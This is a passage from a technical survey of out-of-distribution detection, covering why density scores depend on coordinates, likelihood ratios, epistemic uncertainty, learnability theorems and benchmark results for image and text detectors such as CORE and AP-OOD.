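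But a low-dimensional surface has no volume in the full pixel space, so a distribution confined to it has no ordinary density there for a density score to use. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, think images are unlikely to have such a density and suggest models defined on the surface instead.

### Density depends on the coordinates

Density is probability per unit of length or volume, so it depends on the scale used to record the data. Suppose the waits between requests at the care home follow an exponential distribution with an average of one hour. Measured in hours, a wait of 3.6 seconds has a density of 0.999 and a wait of three hours has a density of 0.05, so the long wait counts as more novel under a density score. If the builder records the natural logarithm of the same waits instead, the densities become 0.001 and 0.15, and the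 short wait counts as more novel, even though both models match the true distribution exactly.

In *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, Le Lan and Dinh (2020) propose that, with unlimited data and model capacity, the result for an input should stay the same under any continuous, invertible change of coordinates, because such a change keeps all the information. Classifiers meet this standard because an object's label doesn't depend on how the object is recorded, but density scores fail it because they can change with the coordinates.

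One dimension is enough to see why. Let F(x) be the probability that a familiar input is at most x. The slope of F at x is the density p(x). Now record u = F(x) in place of x. By the same correction that a normalizing flow uses, this divides the density by the slope, so

p_U(u) = p(x) / F′(x) = p(x) / p(x) = 1.

For a standard Gaussian, x = 0 becomes u = 0.5 and x = 4 becomes u = 0.99997. On the original scale, the density at the first point is about 3,000 times the density at the second, but on the new scale both densities are 1. Typicality doesn't help either, because every input now has exactly the average log-density and so a typicality score of 0. In more dimensions, the same construction works one coordinate at a time, using each coordinate's distribution given the ones before it. It requires a density that is positive throughout a convex region.

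Le Lan and Dinh also show how to produce almost any ranking. They take a continuous function s(x) that stays above some fixed positive number, and stretch one coordinate so that its slope at x is p(x)/s(x). The new density is p(x) divided by that slope, which is s(x). Someone who wanted a detector to pass certain inputs could choose s to be high for those inputs, without changing the model.

Fixing the distribution in advance, as a normalizing flow does when it maps inputs to a Gaussian, doesn't solve the problem in two or more dimensions. Le Lan and Dinh construct a local twist that swaps an ordinary point with an anomalous one and leaves the overall distribution unchanged. Two flows can therefore both map familiar inputs to a perfect Gaussian while one puts a particular input near the dense centre and the other puts it far out.

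These constructions are artificial, so Le Lan and Dinh add an example in ordinary pixel values. Almost all the pixels are shades of black, about one in 1,000 is white, and one in 10,000 is a particular dark grey. The white pixels occupy a region of colour space with a thousandth of the volume of the black region, so both have the same density. A density score flags only the grey pixels, although a person looking at the picture would pick out the white ones. Flagging the grey pixels is reasonable because they are rarer, but the score fails on the white pixels because it cannot flag them without flagging the black ones too.

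Density in pixel coordinates may still work well for some data, since nobody chooses those coordinates to fool a detector. But a builder who uses density assumes, usually without saying so, that the coordinates suit the kind of novelty that matters.

The change-of-variables argument also applies only to continuous inputs. A sentence has a probability, not a density, and recoding it invertibly doesn't change that probability. But its novelty score still depends on which inputs someone decides to count as the same. Li and colleagues imagine familiar data with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common overall and a model records breeds, each dog breed is 100 times less probable than each cat breed, so every dog looks more novel than every cat. A model that records only "dog" or "cat" treats them alike.

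### Rare under one distribution, or likely under another

A ratio of two densities avoids the coordinate problem, because stretching the scale divides both by the same slope. It is also closer to what a referral rule needs. If π is the share of inputs that are OOD, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a particular input is OOD as

p(OOD|x) = π p_ood(x) / (π p_ood(x) + (1 − π) p_id(x)).

The probability that an input is novel depends on more than the familiar density p_id(x). Li and colleagues give an example in which familiar inputs come from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, written N(0, 1), and novel inputs come from N(2, 1). The familiar density is the same at x = 3 and x = −3, so a system using a density score must either refer both inputs or accept both. If half of all inputs are novel, the probability of novelty is 98% at 3 but only 0.03% at −3, so referring the second input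 wastes a person's time.

If the builder models the familiar data as N(μ, 1) and flags inputs with low density under that model, the model describes the data best at μ = 0. But Li and colleagues show that detection is best as μ goes to minus infinity, because a model centred far below the data ranks every larger x as more novel, which is the right ordering here. The AUROC can be calculated exactly, and the third column below adds the case where the novel inputs lie on the other side of the familiar data.

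| Mean μ of the model | AUROC, novel inputs from N(2, 1) | AUROC, novel inputs from N(−2, 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (the true value) | 0.855 | 0.855 |
| −1 | 0.919 | 0.500 |
| Towards −∞ | 0.921 | 0.079 |

The misplaced models do well in the second column because they contain a correct guess about where novelty will come from. When the guess is wrong, they do no better than chance, or much worse. The true model loses some accuracy in each case, but it is the safer choice for a builder who knows nothing about the novel inputs. If those inputs come equally from both sides, the true model gives the best possible ranking.

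So Li and colleagues are right that a better density model need not be a better detector, but the example doesn't make density useless. Le Lan and Dinh cite Bishop's observation that a density score is a ratio of the modeled density to a uniform density, which represents the novel inputs. The score is therefore ideal when novelty is spread evenly over the chosen coordinates. This is the earlier coordinate problem again, because inputs spread evenly in one set of coordinates may be spread unevenly in another.

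### Do generative models fail because of overlap or poor estimation?

These arguments bear on a dispute about real generative models, which sometimes give unfamiliar images higher likelihoods than the images they trained on. Nalisnick and colleagues suspect the typical set: unfamiliar images may sit in a dense region that holds almost no probability. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem give a related explanation that also works for a perfect model. If inputs come from a distribution Q and the model is P, the average density score is

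E_Q[−log p(x)] = KL(Q ‖ P) + H(Q).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q ‖ P) measures how badly P describes the inputs, and the entropy H(Q) measures how varied they are. Only the divergence is relevant to novelty. If the unfamiliar inputs are much less varied than the familiar ones, their lower entropy can outweigh their higher divergence.

The 3,072-dimensional Gaussian shows how large the effect can be. In this example, familiar inputs have a standard deviation of 1 in every coordinate, unfamiliar inputs have the same centre but a standard deviation of 0.5, and the model matches the distribution of familiar inputs exactly.

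| Inputs | Divergence from the model | Entropy | Average density score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar | 0 | 4,359 | 4,359 |
| Unfamiliar | 977 | 2,230 | 3,207 |

On average, the unfamiliar inputs score as more familiar than the familiar ones by 1,152 nats. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem use Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity is far from its average, to draw conclusions about individual inputs from such a gap. Here it guarantees that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher likelihood than a random familiar one at least 99.8% of the time.

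A likelihood ratio removes the entropy term H(Q). If p₀ is the density of the background model P₀, the average of log p₀(x) − log p(x) over inputs from Q is KL(Q ‖ P) − KL(Q ‖ P₀). But unfamiliar inputs can still get low scores if P₀ describes them badly.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, attribute these failures to poor estimation instead. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem read this argument as assuming that familiar and unfamiliar images do not overlap at all. If so, a perfect model would give every unfamiliar image a likelihood of zero. Real models give such images ordinary or even high likelihoods, so under this assumption the models must be wrong.

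Le Lan and Dinh object to the assumption that the two groups are completely separate. Adding even a little Gaussian noise to the familiar images makes their density positive everywhere, so the two groups overlap. But a positive density can still be extremely small, so this doesn't settle whether a perfect model would fail.

A simple calculation gives a condition. Suppose familiar images are clean images, far apart and equally common, plus noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel value. An unfamiliar clean image lies at distance D from the nearest of them. A noisy familiar image lies at about σ√d from its own clean version, so a perfect model gives the unfamiliar image the higher density if

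D < σ√d.

With d = 3,072 and D = 10, the unfamiliar image's log density is about 1,486 nats above that of a typical familiar image when the noise is σ = 1, and about 3,464 nats below it when σ = 0.1. The distributions overlap in both cases, but a perfect density model would fail only in the first. The outcome depends on the distance between the groups relative to the variation within the familiar group.

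Nobody knows the true distribution of photographs, so neither side can check this condition directly. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem accept that poor fit may be part of the explanation. Training a better model should help if the problem is poor fit, but if the problem is overlap or entropy, a better model will keep making the same mistakes until someone changes the score.

### Uncertainty about the model's parameters

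Some detectors measure a model's uncertainty about its own parameters, called epistemic uncertainty. The builder keeps a range of plausible parameter settings Θ instead of one, and measures how much their predictions disagree. Total uncertainty about the label Y then splits into two parts:

H(E[p(y|x, Θ)]) = E[H(p(y|x, Θ))] + I(Y; Θ).

The first term on the right is the uncertainty that remains even when the parameters are known, as with a blurred photograph that could show either of two animals. The second, the mutual information between label and parameters, measures how much different parameter settings disagree about the label. It seems a natural novelty score, because the settings should agree where there was plenty of training data and disagree elsewhere.

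Li and colleagues object that this disagreement disappears as familiar data accumulate. With unlimited familiar examples, the range of plausible parameters shrinks to a point and I(Y; Θ) goes to zero for every input. Every input would then score as familiar, even though new kinds of input can still arrive.

For instance, suppose a classifier multiplies the input x by a single weight to get a logit, and n familiar examples determine that weight to within 1/√n. The uncertainty in the logit is then |x|/√n. With 100 examples, it is 0.1 for a familiar input at x = 1 and 5 for a novel one at x = 50. With a million examples, it is 0.001 and 0.05. A system that refers inputs to a human when the uncertainty exceeds 1 would refer the novel input after 100 examples but accept it after a million, although the input is just as novel.

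The argument refutes the idea that epistemic uncertainty is the probability of being OOD, but it has two limits. First, although the score shrinks toward zero, the ranking doesn't necessarily get worse. In this example the novel input remains 50 times as uncertain as the familiar one, so a builder who recalibrated the threshold would still catch it. Second, unlimited familiar data determine only the parameters that affect familiar inputs. If a feature is zero in every training example, the data don't constrain its weight, and the uncertainty remains for any new input in which that feature appears. How useful epistemic uncertainty is for ranking inputs therefore depends on what the model leaves undetermined.

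### When familiar data are enough to learn from

The results so far concern particular scores, but learning theorists have also asked whether any method could learn to detect OOD inputs from familiar examples alone. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), which extends a 2022 conference paper, starts with a list of the pairs of familiar and novel distributions that the builder considers possible. Detection counts as learnable if some algorithm, given n familiar examples, comes within ε(n) of the best available rule on average, where ε(n) is the same for every pair on the list and shrinks to zero as n grows.

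If the list contains every possible pair, detection isn't learnable, except in trivial cases where there is effectively only one rule to choose from. This is because familiar and novel requests can overlap. Suppose one kind of request makes up 10% of familiar requests and 50% of novel ones. If 1% of all requests are novel, accepting this kind is right, because 9.9% of all requests are familiar ones of this kind and only 0.5% are novel ones. If half of all requests are novel, the figures are 5% and 25%, so referring this kind is right. The training examples are the same in both situations, so no algorithm can use them to determine which situation it is in.

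Which detector has the best AUROC doesn't depend on how common novel inputs are, but it does depend on what they look like. In the Gaussian example, the best ranking for novel inputs around 2 is the reverse of the best ranking for those around −2. Each ranking achieves an AUROC of 0.921 on its own problem, but no single ranking can average more than 0.855 over the two, however many familiar examples the builder collects.

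Fang and colleagues prove that detection can remain unlearnable even when familiar and novel inputs never overlap. Their theorem covers families of rules with finite VC dimension, a measure of how flexibly a family can divide up inputs. Neural networks of a fixed design generally have finite VC dimension, which normally guarantees that ordinary classification is learnable. For fully connected networks, detection without overlap is learnable exactly when the set of possible inputs is finite.

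Digital images form a finite set, but the number of possible 32 by 32 colour images has about 7,400 digits. If finiteness is the only restriction, a system could refer every image that doesn't exactly match a training example, but this works only after the builder has collected nearly every familiar image.

Fang and colleagues also show when detection is learnable, assuming the list contains finitely many familiar distributions and the inputs are bounded. It is learnable exactly when, for each familiar distribution, a single rule can come arbitrarily close to the best performance on familiar inputs and on every associated novel distribution at once. They conclude that builders should not expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

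*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) reaches a less pessimistic conclusion by separating two meanings of "learnable". In the strict, uniform sense, the builder can state in advance how many examples will be enough for any pair on the list. In the weaker, non-uniform sense, the algorithm eventually stops with a good rule, but nobody can bound in advance how many examples it will need.

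They first prove that non-overlap alone is not enough, even in the weaker sense. For example, familiar inputs might fill an interval in one world, while in another they occupy a vast number of separate points in that interval and novel inputs lie in the gaps. If there are enough points, a training sample from the second world looks just like one from the first. An algorithm that accepts inputs in the gaps then misses the novel inputs in the second world, while one that refers them to a human also refers familiar inputs in the first.

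Further assumptions exclude such cases:

| Assumption, besides no overlap | Learnable without a sample size fixed in advance? | Learnable with one? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | No | No |
| A gap wider than τ between familiar and novel inputs | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has bounded width |
| Familiar or novel inputs have a density that changes smoothly | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has bounded width |
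| The familiar region is convex (two or more dimensions) | No | No |
| The familiar region is convex and familiar inputs have a density | Yes | No, even with bounded width |

The algorithm for the second row accepts every input that could not be novel under any pair on the list. Novel inputs in this row are always more than τ from familiar ones, so the algorithm accepts anything within τ of a training example and refers the rest. This is the nearest-neighbour score with k = 1 and a threshold of τ. It never accepts a novel input, and it refers fewer familiar inputs as the training data grow.

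The guarantee can require an impossible amount of data. If familiar inputs fill a ball ten times as wide as the gap, covering it takes at least 5^d examples in d dimensions, which is 3,125 in 5 dimensions and about 95 trillion in 20. The amount of data needed therefore depends heavily on whether real data lie near a low-dimensional surface.

The builder also has to know τ and cannot learn it from familiar examples. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may work because real data and benchmarks have convenient properties of this kind, or because the samples are not worst cases. Either explanation is consistent with the impossibility theorems, which show only that any method must fail on at least one pair from the list.

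In the care home, if the score measures wording, the assumption of a gap is plausible for a request in an unfamiliar dialect. It is much less plausible for the daughter's message in case B, which may be closer in wording to a routine request about tablets than two routine requests are to each other. If so, collecting more routine messages would only make her message look more familiar.

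## What experiments on images and text have found

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a normalizing flow, on CIFAR-10 photographs. They then computed likelihoods for held-out CIFAR-10 photographs and for images from SVHN, a collection of house numbers photographed from the street. The SVHN images got higher likelihoods than the CIFAR-10 ones. Researchers had widely expected such a model to give unfamiliar images lower likelihoods, and some had proposed using one to screen a classifier's inputs. The experiment led to a dispute over why generative models misjudge unfamiliar images.

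### Why house numbers looked familiar

Nalisnick and colleagues report likelihoods in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of values in the image. A lower figure means a higher likelihood, so the image ranks as more familiar under a density score.

| Training data | Training images | Held-out images of the same kind | Unfamiliar images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 3.386 | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |
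| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 2.902 | 2.958 | 1.833 (handwritten digits, MNIST) |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a gap of 1.075 bits per dimension means the average log-likelihood of the house numbers was about 2,289 nats higher than that of the held-out photographs. The whole histogram of house numbers was shifted towards higher likelihoods, so a few odd pictures can't explain the gap. An autoregressive model and a variational autoencoder gave the same result, as did Glow trained on celebrity faces. Glow trained on ImageNet gave higher likelihoods to both the house numbers and the CIFAR photographs than to ImageNet images. Images of one uniform colour had the highest likelihoods, at 0.589 bits per dimension for the CIFAR-10 model.

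Nalisnick and colleagues explain the result by how much the pixels vary. Suppose the familiar and unfamiliar images have the same average image. If H is the matrix of second derivatives of log p at that average, and Σ_new and Σ_old are the covariances of the two sets, the unfamiliar images' average advantage in log-likelihood is roughly

½ Tr[H (Σ_new − Σ_old)].

In one dimension this is half the curvature of log p times the difference in variance. The curvature is negative when the density peaks in the middle, so unfamiliar data with a smaller variance get a higher log-likelihood on average. For the Gaussian example in the previous section, the formula gives the same gap of 1,152 nats.

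The real data fit this pattern. The average images were similar, but the house numbers had lower variance in all three colour channels. Summed over pixels, the variances were 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for the house numbers and 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. If this explanation is right, fading an image towards grey should also raise its likelihood, and it did for both sets.

The derivation is a local approximation that its inventors call crude, and it covers only flows that stretch space by the same amount everywhere. Ordinary Glow does not, so they trained a version that does, and it also assigned higher likelihoods to the house numbers. For such a flow, the sign of the formula doesn't depend on the parameters, so averaging several models should not help. An ensemble of five ordinary Glow models left the gap almost unchanged. Stopping the training early would not have helped either, because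 the house numbers had higher likelihoods throughout.

Reversing the score to refer images with unusually high likelihoods would work only in some cases. It would refer the house numbers, but when Glow was trained on house numbers, CIFAR-10 photographs did not get higher likelihoods, so the reversed score would not have referred them.

### Repairing the score

Ren and colleagues reproduced the failure with another autoregressive model, then tried their likelihood ratio, which subtracts a background model's log-likelihood from the original model's. The table gives the AUROC with and without this correction, and for WAIC, an alternative fix that averages log-likelihoods over several independently trained models and subtracts their variance.

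| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | Density | Likelihood ratio | WAIC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clothing | Handwritten digits | 0.089 | 0.994 | 0.221 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | House numbers | 0.095 | 0.930 | – |
| Bacteria discovered before 2011 | Bacteria discovered after 2016 | 0.626 | 0.755 | 0.628 |

In the first row, the density score mostly measured how much of the picture was black. The likelihood had a correlation of 0.85 with the share of black pixels, and digits have more black around them than clothes do. The ratio removed nearly all of this effect.

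The bacteria test is harder and more realistic. Ren and colleagues defined unfamiliar classes by their date of discovery rather than borrowing an unrelated dataset. They trained the model on DNA fragments from 10 classes of bacteria, then added fragments from 60 classes discovered after the cutoff to the test. The ratio did better than density, but it still ranked about one pair in four the wrong way round, even after they had tuned the background model on other bacteria discovered between 2011 and 2016. Detection was generally better for classes genetically farther from the familiar ones.

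A typicality test should help with the house numbers, because it flags likelihoods that are unusually high or low, and theirs are on average far higher than those of the photographs. The test is much less useful when the likelihoods are similar. The likelihoods of familiar and unfamiliar bacteria largely overlap, so no score that uses only the likelihood of a single fragment could separate them well. In the ImageNet experiment, the likelihoods of the CIFAR photographs were also only modestly higher than those of ImageNet's own images.

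Another option is to change the prior, the simple distribution onto which a flow maps familiar images. Nalisnick and colleagues argue that replacing the Gaussian with a Laplace or logistic distribution would not help a flow that stretches space evenly, because their log densities also curve downwards and the formula keeps its sign. This prediction relies on the same rough approximation and does not cover priors with other shapes.

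Improving a generative model's fit to familiar images can make it worse at detecting unfamiliar ones. Li and colleagues fitted a Gaussian to each ImageNet category, using the features of a trained classifier, and then worsened the fit by moving the covariance towards the identity matrix in steps. Each step lowered the likelihood of familiar images and improved detection of new categories. They also trained flows of different sizes on celebrity faces and tested how well they detected CIFAR-10 images. The flows with the worst likelihood detected them poorly, but past a certain point AUROC fell as likelihood improved.

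A test of a diffusion model had mixed results. Diffusion models, which are behind many image generators, learn to remove noise from pictures, and their error gives an approximate bound on the likelihood they assign to a picture. A model trained on ImageNet did reasonably well at detecting photographs of plants and animals from the iNaturalist collection. It failed badly on a collection of close-up pictures of textures, and could often reconstruct noisy versions of them accurately even though it hadn't trained on that collection.

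These results are evidence against the idea that a better fit will fix detection, but poor estimation could still be causing the failures. Likelihood on held-out familiar images measures how well a model fits familiar images, and a model can improve on those while still estimating likelihood badly for unfamiliar ones.

### Dogs among the cats

Classifiers fail in a different way. In a small experiment, Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a convolutional network with 18 layers, to recognise airplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy. When they used the Mahalanobis distance between features to detect dogs, which were not in the training classes, the AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing. The features of the dogs almost completely overlapped those of the cats, because the network did not need to know what separates cats from dogs to tell a cat from an airplane or a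 truck.

A network can tell three categories apart without learning much, so the tests on ImageNet, which has a thousand categories, are more important. Li and colleagues took four networks trained on ImageNet and three unfamiliar test sets: textures, iNaturalist photographs, and ImageNet-OOD, which contains objects outside the thousand categories. For each pair of network and test set, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learned from labelled features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. Even with this information, which no real detector gets, the oracle made mistakes on held-out images from the harder test sets.

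The oracle's remaining error shows that many familiar and unfamiliar images were so mixed together in these features that a linear classifier couldn't separate them even when given the answers. Li and colleagues call this error irreducible and say that no method based on these features could avoid it. That claim is too strong, because a linear classifier can draw only a flat boundary, and a more flexible one might separate some of the images that the oracle confused.

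The oracle also did better than the real detectors, so the detectors were leaving some useful information unused. To find out how much, Li and colleagues reduced the features to a few main directions and kept the number of directions (32, 64, 128 or 256) that worked best for each test set. AUROC for the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. For vision transformers, a newer type of network that divides an image into patches, this closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle.

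But a builder could not have made this choice in advance. The 32 directions that helped most with ImageNet-OOD made the same detector considerably worse on textures and iNaturalist. The relative Mahalanobis distance is designed to discount uninformative features using only familiar data, but it brought little or no improvement on the transformers. The experiment illustrates the earlier mathematical point that the best score depends on what the novel inputs are.

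### Confident answers to unfamiliar inputs

Scores based on a classifier's logits have the same problem, because the network computes its logits from its features. In another small test, Li and colleagues trained a network to tell cars from trucks, then gave it images of dogs. It labelled many of the dogs as trucks, with about the same spread of confidence as for real trucks.

Averaged across fourteen ImageNet-trained networks and the three unfamiliar test sets, softmax confidence had an FPR@95 of 66.5%, so it accepted about two-thirds of the unfamiliar images. Energy and two other logit scores averaged more than 60%. On striped textures, all the logit scores did about as well as chance.

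Familiar images caused errors too. Some ImageNet photographs show several objects and so have more than one correct label, and the networks were less certain about these. When Li and colleagues tried to distinguish these photographs from ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC was only about 0.6. This is a failure of novelty detection, but a person might still be the right one to choose between two defensible labels. The photographs are similar to case D in the care home, where the request is familiar but people disagree about the answer.

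The same scores did even worse on text. Li and colleagues used BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Its training sentences came from sources such as fiction and transcribed conversations. On SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs based on image captions, FPR@95 was 95% or 96% for every logit score. On QNLI, a question-answering dataset, it was 83% to 88% according to their table but above 92% according to their text.

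The SNLI sentence pairs use the same three labels as the training data, so they differ from it mostly in source. If BART labels them correctly, a referral system should accept them, and a detector that flagged them all would create work for no benefit. Li and colleagues report that BART was 96.3% accurate on familiar pairs, but they don't report how often it was right about the SNLI pairs it accepted, so the result doesn't show whether accepting them was the right decision.

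### Training with examples of the unfamiliar

If training on familiar data alone doesn't enable a network to detect unfamiliar inputs, developers can add examples of other things to the training data. Outlier exposure trains the classifier to give every category equal probability on a collection of outliers. The total loss is the ordinary classification loss on familiar images plus α times a penalty for departing from equal probabilities on the outliers.

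Li and colleagues trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in the usual way and another with outlier exposure, using α = 0.5 and photographs from other categories. Outlier exposure improved detection on most of the test sets that showed new categories, but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from photographs.

The second network's accuracy also fell by more than 10%, compared with ordinary training, on images of CIFAR-10 categories that came from other collections or had been altered with noise, blur, fog and similar effects. Training the network to give low-confidence predictions on a wide range of pictures had made it worse at handling harmless variation. This is a drawback for referral, because a system that classifies fewer altered images correctly needs human help with more of them.

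A related method adds an "other" category. Li and colleagues taught a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, and supplied cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". The network correctly placed bottles and cans in that category, but it often failed with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups. It had learned what cups and skyscrapers look like, so it classed new objects as "other" only if they resembled those examples.

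They also tested epistemic uncertainty. Using features from an ImageNet network, they trained a final layer to recognise airplanes, dogs and trucks, and kept a range of plausible settings for its weights. With more training data, the range narrowed and detection got worse, approaching that of a network with a single fixed setting. A narrower range does not always worsen the ranking, as the earlier example with one weight showed.

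### Larger networks and more data

Scale is the best-supported answer to these failures. A network trained on more varied pictures learns more features, and some of them may separate cats from dogs even if it wasn't trained to tell them apart. In Li and colleagues' own results on ImageNet-OOD, FPR@95 for softmax confidence was 83.2% with a ResNet-18 but 56.2% with ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a very large transformer first trained on unlabeled images from the internet.

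They consider this insufficient because progress on the harder test sets is slow. Even for the largest network, the oracle had an error above 5% on ImageNet-OOD, though 5% is small compared with most results in this section. The best of six ordinary scores did clearly worse than the oracle, which suggests that large networks hold more information about novelty than current scores extract.

Li and colleagues also compared 54 networks of nine types. Networks more accurate on ImageNet generally detected unfamiliar images better. Above about 75% accuracy, the data used for pretraining mattered more. Some networks improved sharply on ImageNet-OOD with almost no change in accuracy. They had trained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD takes its images.

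Those networks had already learned from the pictures used to test the detector. The pictures were unfamiliar only in that they showed objects outside the final classifier's thousand categories. The detector may still be useful, since a builder wants it to flag objects that the system can't label. But its score is a poor guide to how it would handle something absent from all of the training data, and few builders can check what a large pretrained network has learned from.

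A comparison of many published networks can't isolate the effect of size either. According to *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026), when architecture, capacity and familiar data all change together, nobody can tell which caused a difference in detection. Its experiments hold the architecture and familiar data fixed and vary only the training strategy.

### How current methods compare

Some novelty scores perform well on far OOD data. In Yang and colleagues' comparison for CORE, ViM reached an AUROC of 0.991 on iNaturalist with Swin-B, an image transformer trained on ImageNet. ComboOOD, which adds a Mahalanobis distance to a nearest-neighbour distance, reached 0.979 on images of house numbers with a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred categories. So good feature scores can now easily detect images that density scores failed to detect in 2018.

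How far inputs are from the training data only roughly predicts how hard they are to detect, though. With the same ResNet-18, the energy score had an AUROC of 0.792 on CIFAR-10 photographs, which are near OOD for this network, but only 0.731 on handwritten digits, which are far OOD.

Yang and colleagues compared 17 scores in five settings, averaging over eight unfamiliar test sets in each. The table shows the AUROC of seven of the scores. From left to right, the networks are two convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-100, one convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and two transformers trained on ImageNet.

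| Score | ResNet-18 | WideResNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B | Swin-B | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax confidence | 0.782 | 0.744 | 0.788 | 0.799 | 0.850 | 0.792 |
| Energy | 0.803 | 0.772 | 0.820 | 0.793 | 0.840 | 0.806 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.663 | 0.775 | 0.636 | 0.772 | 0.879 | 0.745 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.815 | 0.808 | 0.730 | 0.448 | 0.836 | 0.727 |
| ASH | 0.808 | 0.774 | 0.837 | 0.368 | 0.534 | 0.664 |
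| ComboOOD | 0.877 | 0.851 | 0.767 | 0.712 | 0.817 | 0.805 |
| CORE | 0.821 | 0.808 | 0.867 | 0.843 | 0.907 | 0.849 |

ASH sets the smaller feature values to zero before recomputing the logits. This works when most features are already close to zero, as in many convolutional networks, but transformers spread information more evenly across features. A builder who chose ASH for its good result on ResNet-50 and then switched to ViT-B would have a detector that ranked unfamiliar images as more familiar than familiar ones.

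Part of the variation comes from how the comparison was designed. Several scores must be set up using familiar images, and for the ImageNet networks Yang and colleagues supplied only about 1% of the training data, or 13 images per category. With all the training data, the nearest-neighbour score on ViT-B rises from 0.448 to 0.778, and ComboOOD on the same network from 0.712 to 0.837. If the full data is used in all five settings, ComboOOD averages about 0.858 and CORE 0.853. CORE's lead therefore depends on having few familiar images, although being able to work with so few is itself an advantage.

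CORE also reports a clear improvement over softmax confidence, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed in 2016. The average AUROC rises from 0.792 to 0.849, and the average FPR@95 falls from 71.0% to 59.2%. At the usual threshold, the newer method still accepts more than half of the unfamiliar images.

Some of the remaining errors come from flaws in the test sets. Collections of unfamiliar images often contain familiar objects by mistake, and a detector that correctly accepts one of these images is scored as wrong. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) compared eleven popular test sets with cleaned versions. Cleaning lowered FPR@95 on all eleven, from an average of 22.6% to 12.2%, and by 25.1 percentage points on one set of species photographs. Older comparisons may therefore have made detectors look worse than they are.

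The same benchmark also produced the least encouraging recent result, with none of 21 detectors, applied to a range of networks, achieving an FPR@95 below 64.4%. Its unfamiliar images come from ImageNet's own validation set, so differences in how people collected the pictures probably help the detectors less. The network that did best elsewhere, EVA02-L-448, averaged 21.2% on other test sets and 65.0% on this one. Scores from the Mahalanobis family were the best or close to it for every network, whereas the plain Mahalanobis distance is among the weakest methods in the table above.

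### Newer results on text

Detecting unfamiliar text is harder to set up, because a language model produces features for every token (a word or piece of a word) and a detector has to combine them. Averaging them is simplest, but an average can hide what is unusual. Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *AP-OOD*, illustrate this with texts of two tokens, each with two features. The tokens lie near (1, 1) and (−1, −1) in familiar texts, and near (−1, 1) and (1, −1) in unfamiliar ones. Both kinds of text average to about (0, 0), so a detector that measures distance between averages cannot separate them.

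The method learns weights for the tokens, so that a particular kind of token counts for more in the average. In the example, giving most of the weight to tokens near (1, 1) moves a familiar text's average towards that point. An unfamiliar text has no tokens near (1, 1), so its average ends up somewhere else.

Hofmann and colleagues first tested the method on a model that summarizes BBC news articles. Such models can fail oddly on unfamiliar input. In earlier work that Hofmann and colleagues mention, a summarizer trained on BBC articles often responded to CNN articles with a notice that all images are copyrighted. The FPR@95 figures below are for scores computed from the input text.

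| Unfamiliar texts | Mahalanobis | Deep SVDD | AP-OOD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 92.2% | 74.2% | 12.9% |
| Articles from 38 other publications | 64.0% | 36.1% | 5.8% |
| Reddit posts | 2.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Casual dialogues | 0.2% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Average | 39.7% | 27.8% | 4.7% |

Deep SVDD, the best earlier method here, trains a network to map familiar texts close to a single point. The older methods could already recognise dialogues and Reddit posts as unfamiliar, so most of the gain comes from news articles by other publishers. These are near cases, similar to the familiar texts, and image detectors have made the least progress on such cases.

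The gain was much smaller for a model that translates English into French. The best earlier method had an average FPR@95 of 77.1%, compared with 70.4% for AP-OOD. The results ranged from 26% for texts about information technology to 94% for one set of news articles. Three of the eight unfamiliar sets were news tests from the same translation competition as the training data, so it is not obvious that a detector should have flagged them.

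Examples of other text improved AP-OOD further, and the improvement grew with the number of examples. Hofmann and colleagues caution that the choice of examples determines where the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar text falls, much as cups and skyscrapers did in the experiment on images. They tried the method on only one small model of the kind that underlies current chatbots. They note that the training data for large models of this kind are often secret and extremely broad, and that training has several stages, so it is unclear which distribution an input must differ from to count as unfamiliar.

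### Who picks the unfamiliar cases

Every experiment in this section required researchers to decide which inputs counted as unfamiliar. They usually took these from a second dataset, with different objects or text from another source. This makes scoring easy, since each input's label is the dataset it came from, but it also lets a detector succeed by recognising how a dataset was put together. Hofmann and colleagues say it is unclear how well results on particular datasets predict detection in general, because most plausible unfamiliar inputs remain untested.

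The date-based test on bacteria most closely resembles how new kinds of input appear in practice, and the likelihood ratio did much worse on it than on the images. None of the test sets contains an ordinary-looking input that raises a new question of value. Nobody has measured how detectors treat such requests, so a detector could have a perfect AUROC on every test set and still let the daughter's message in case B through.

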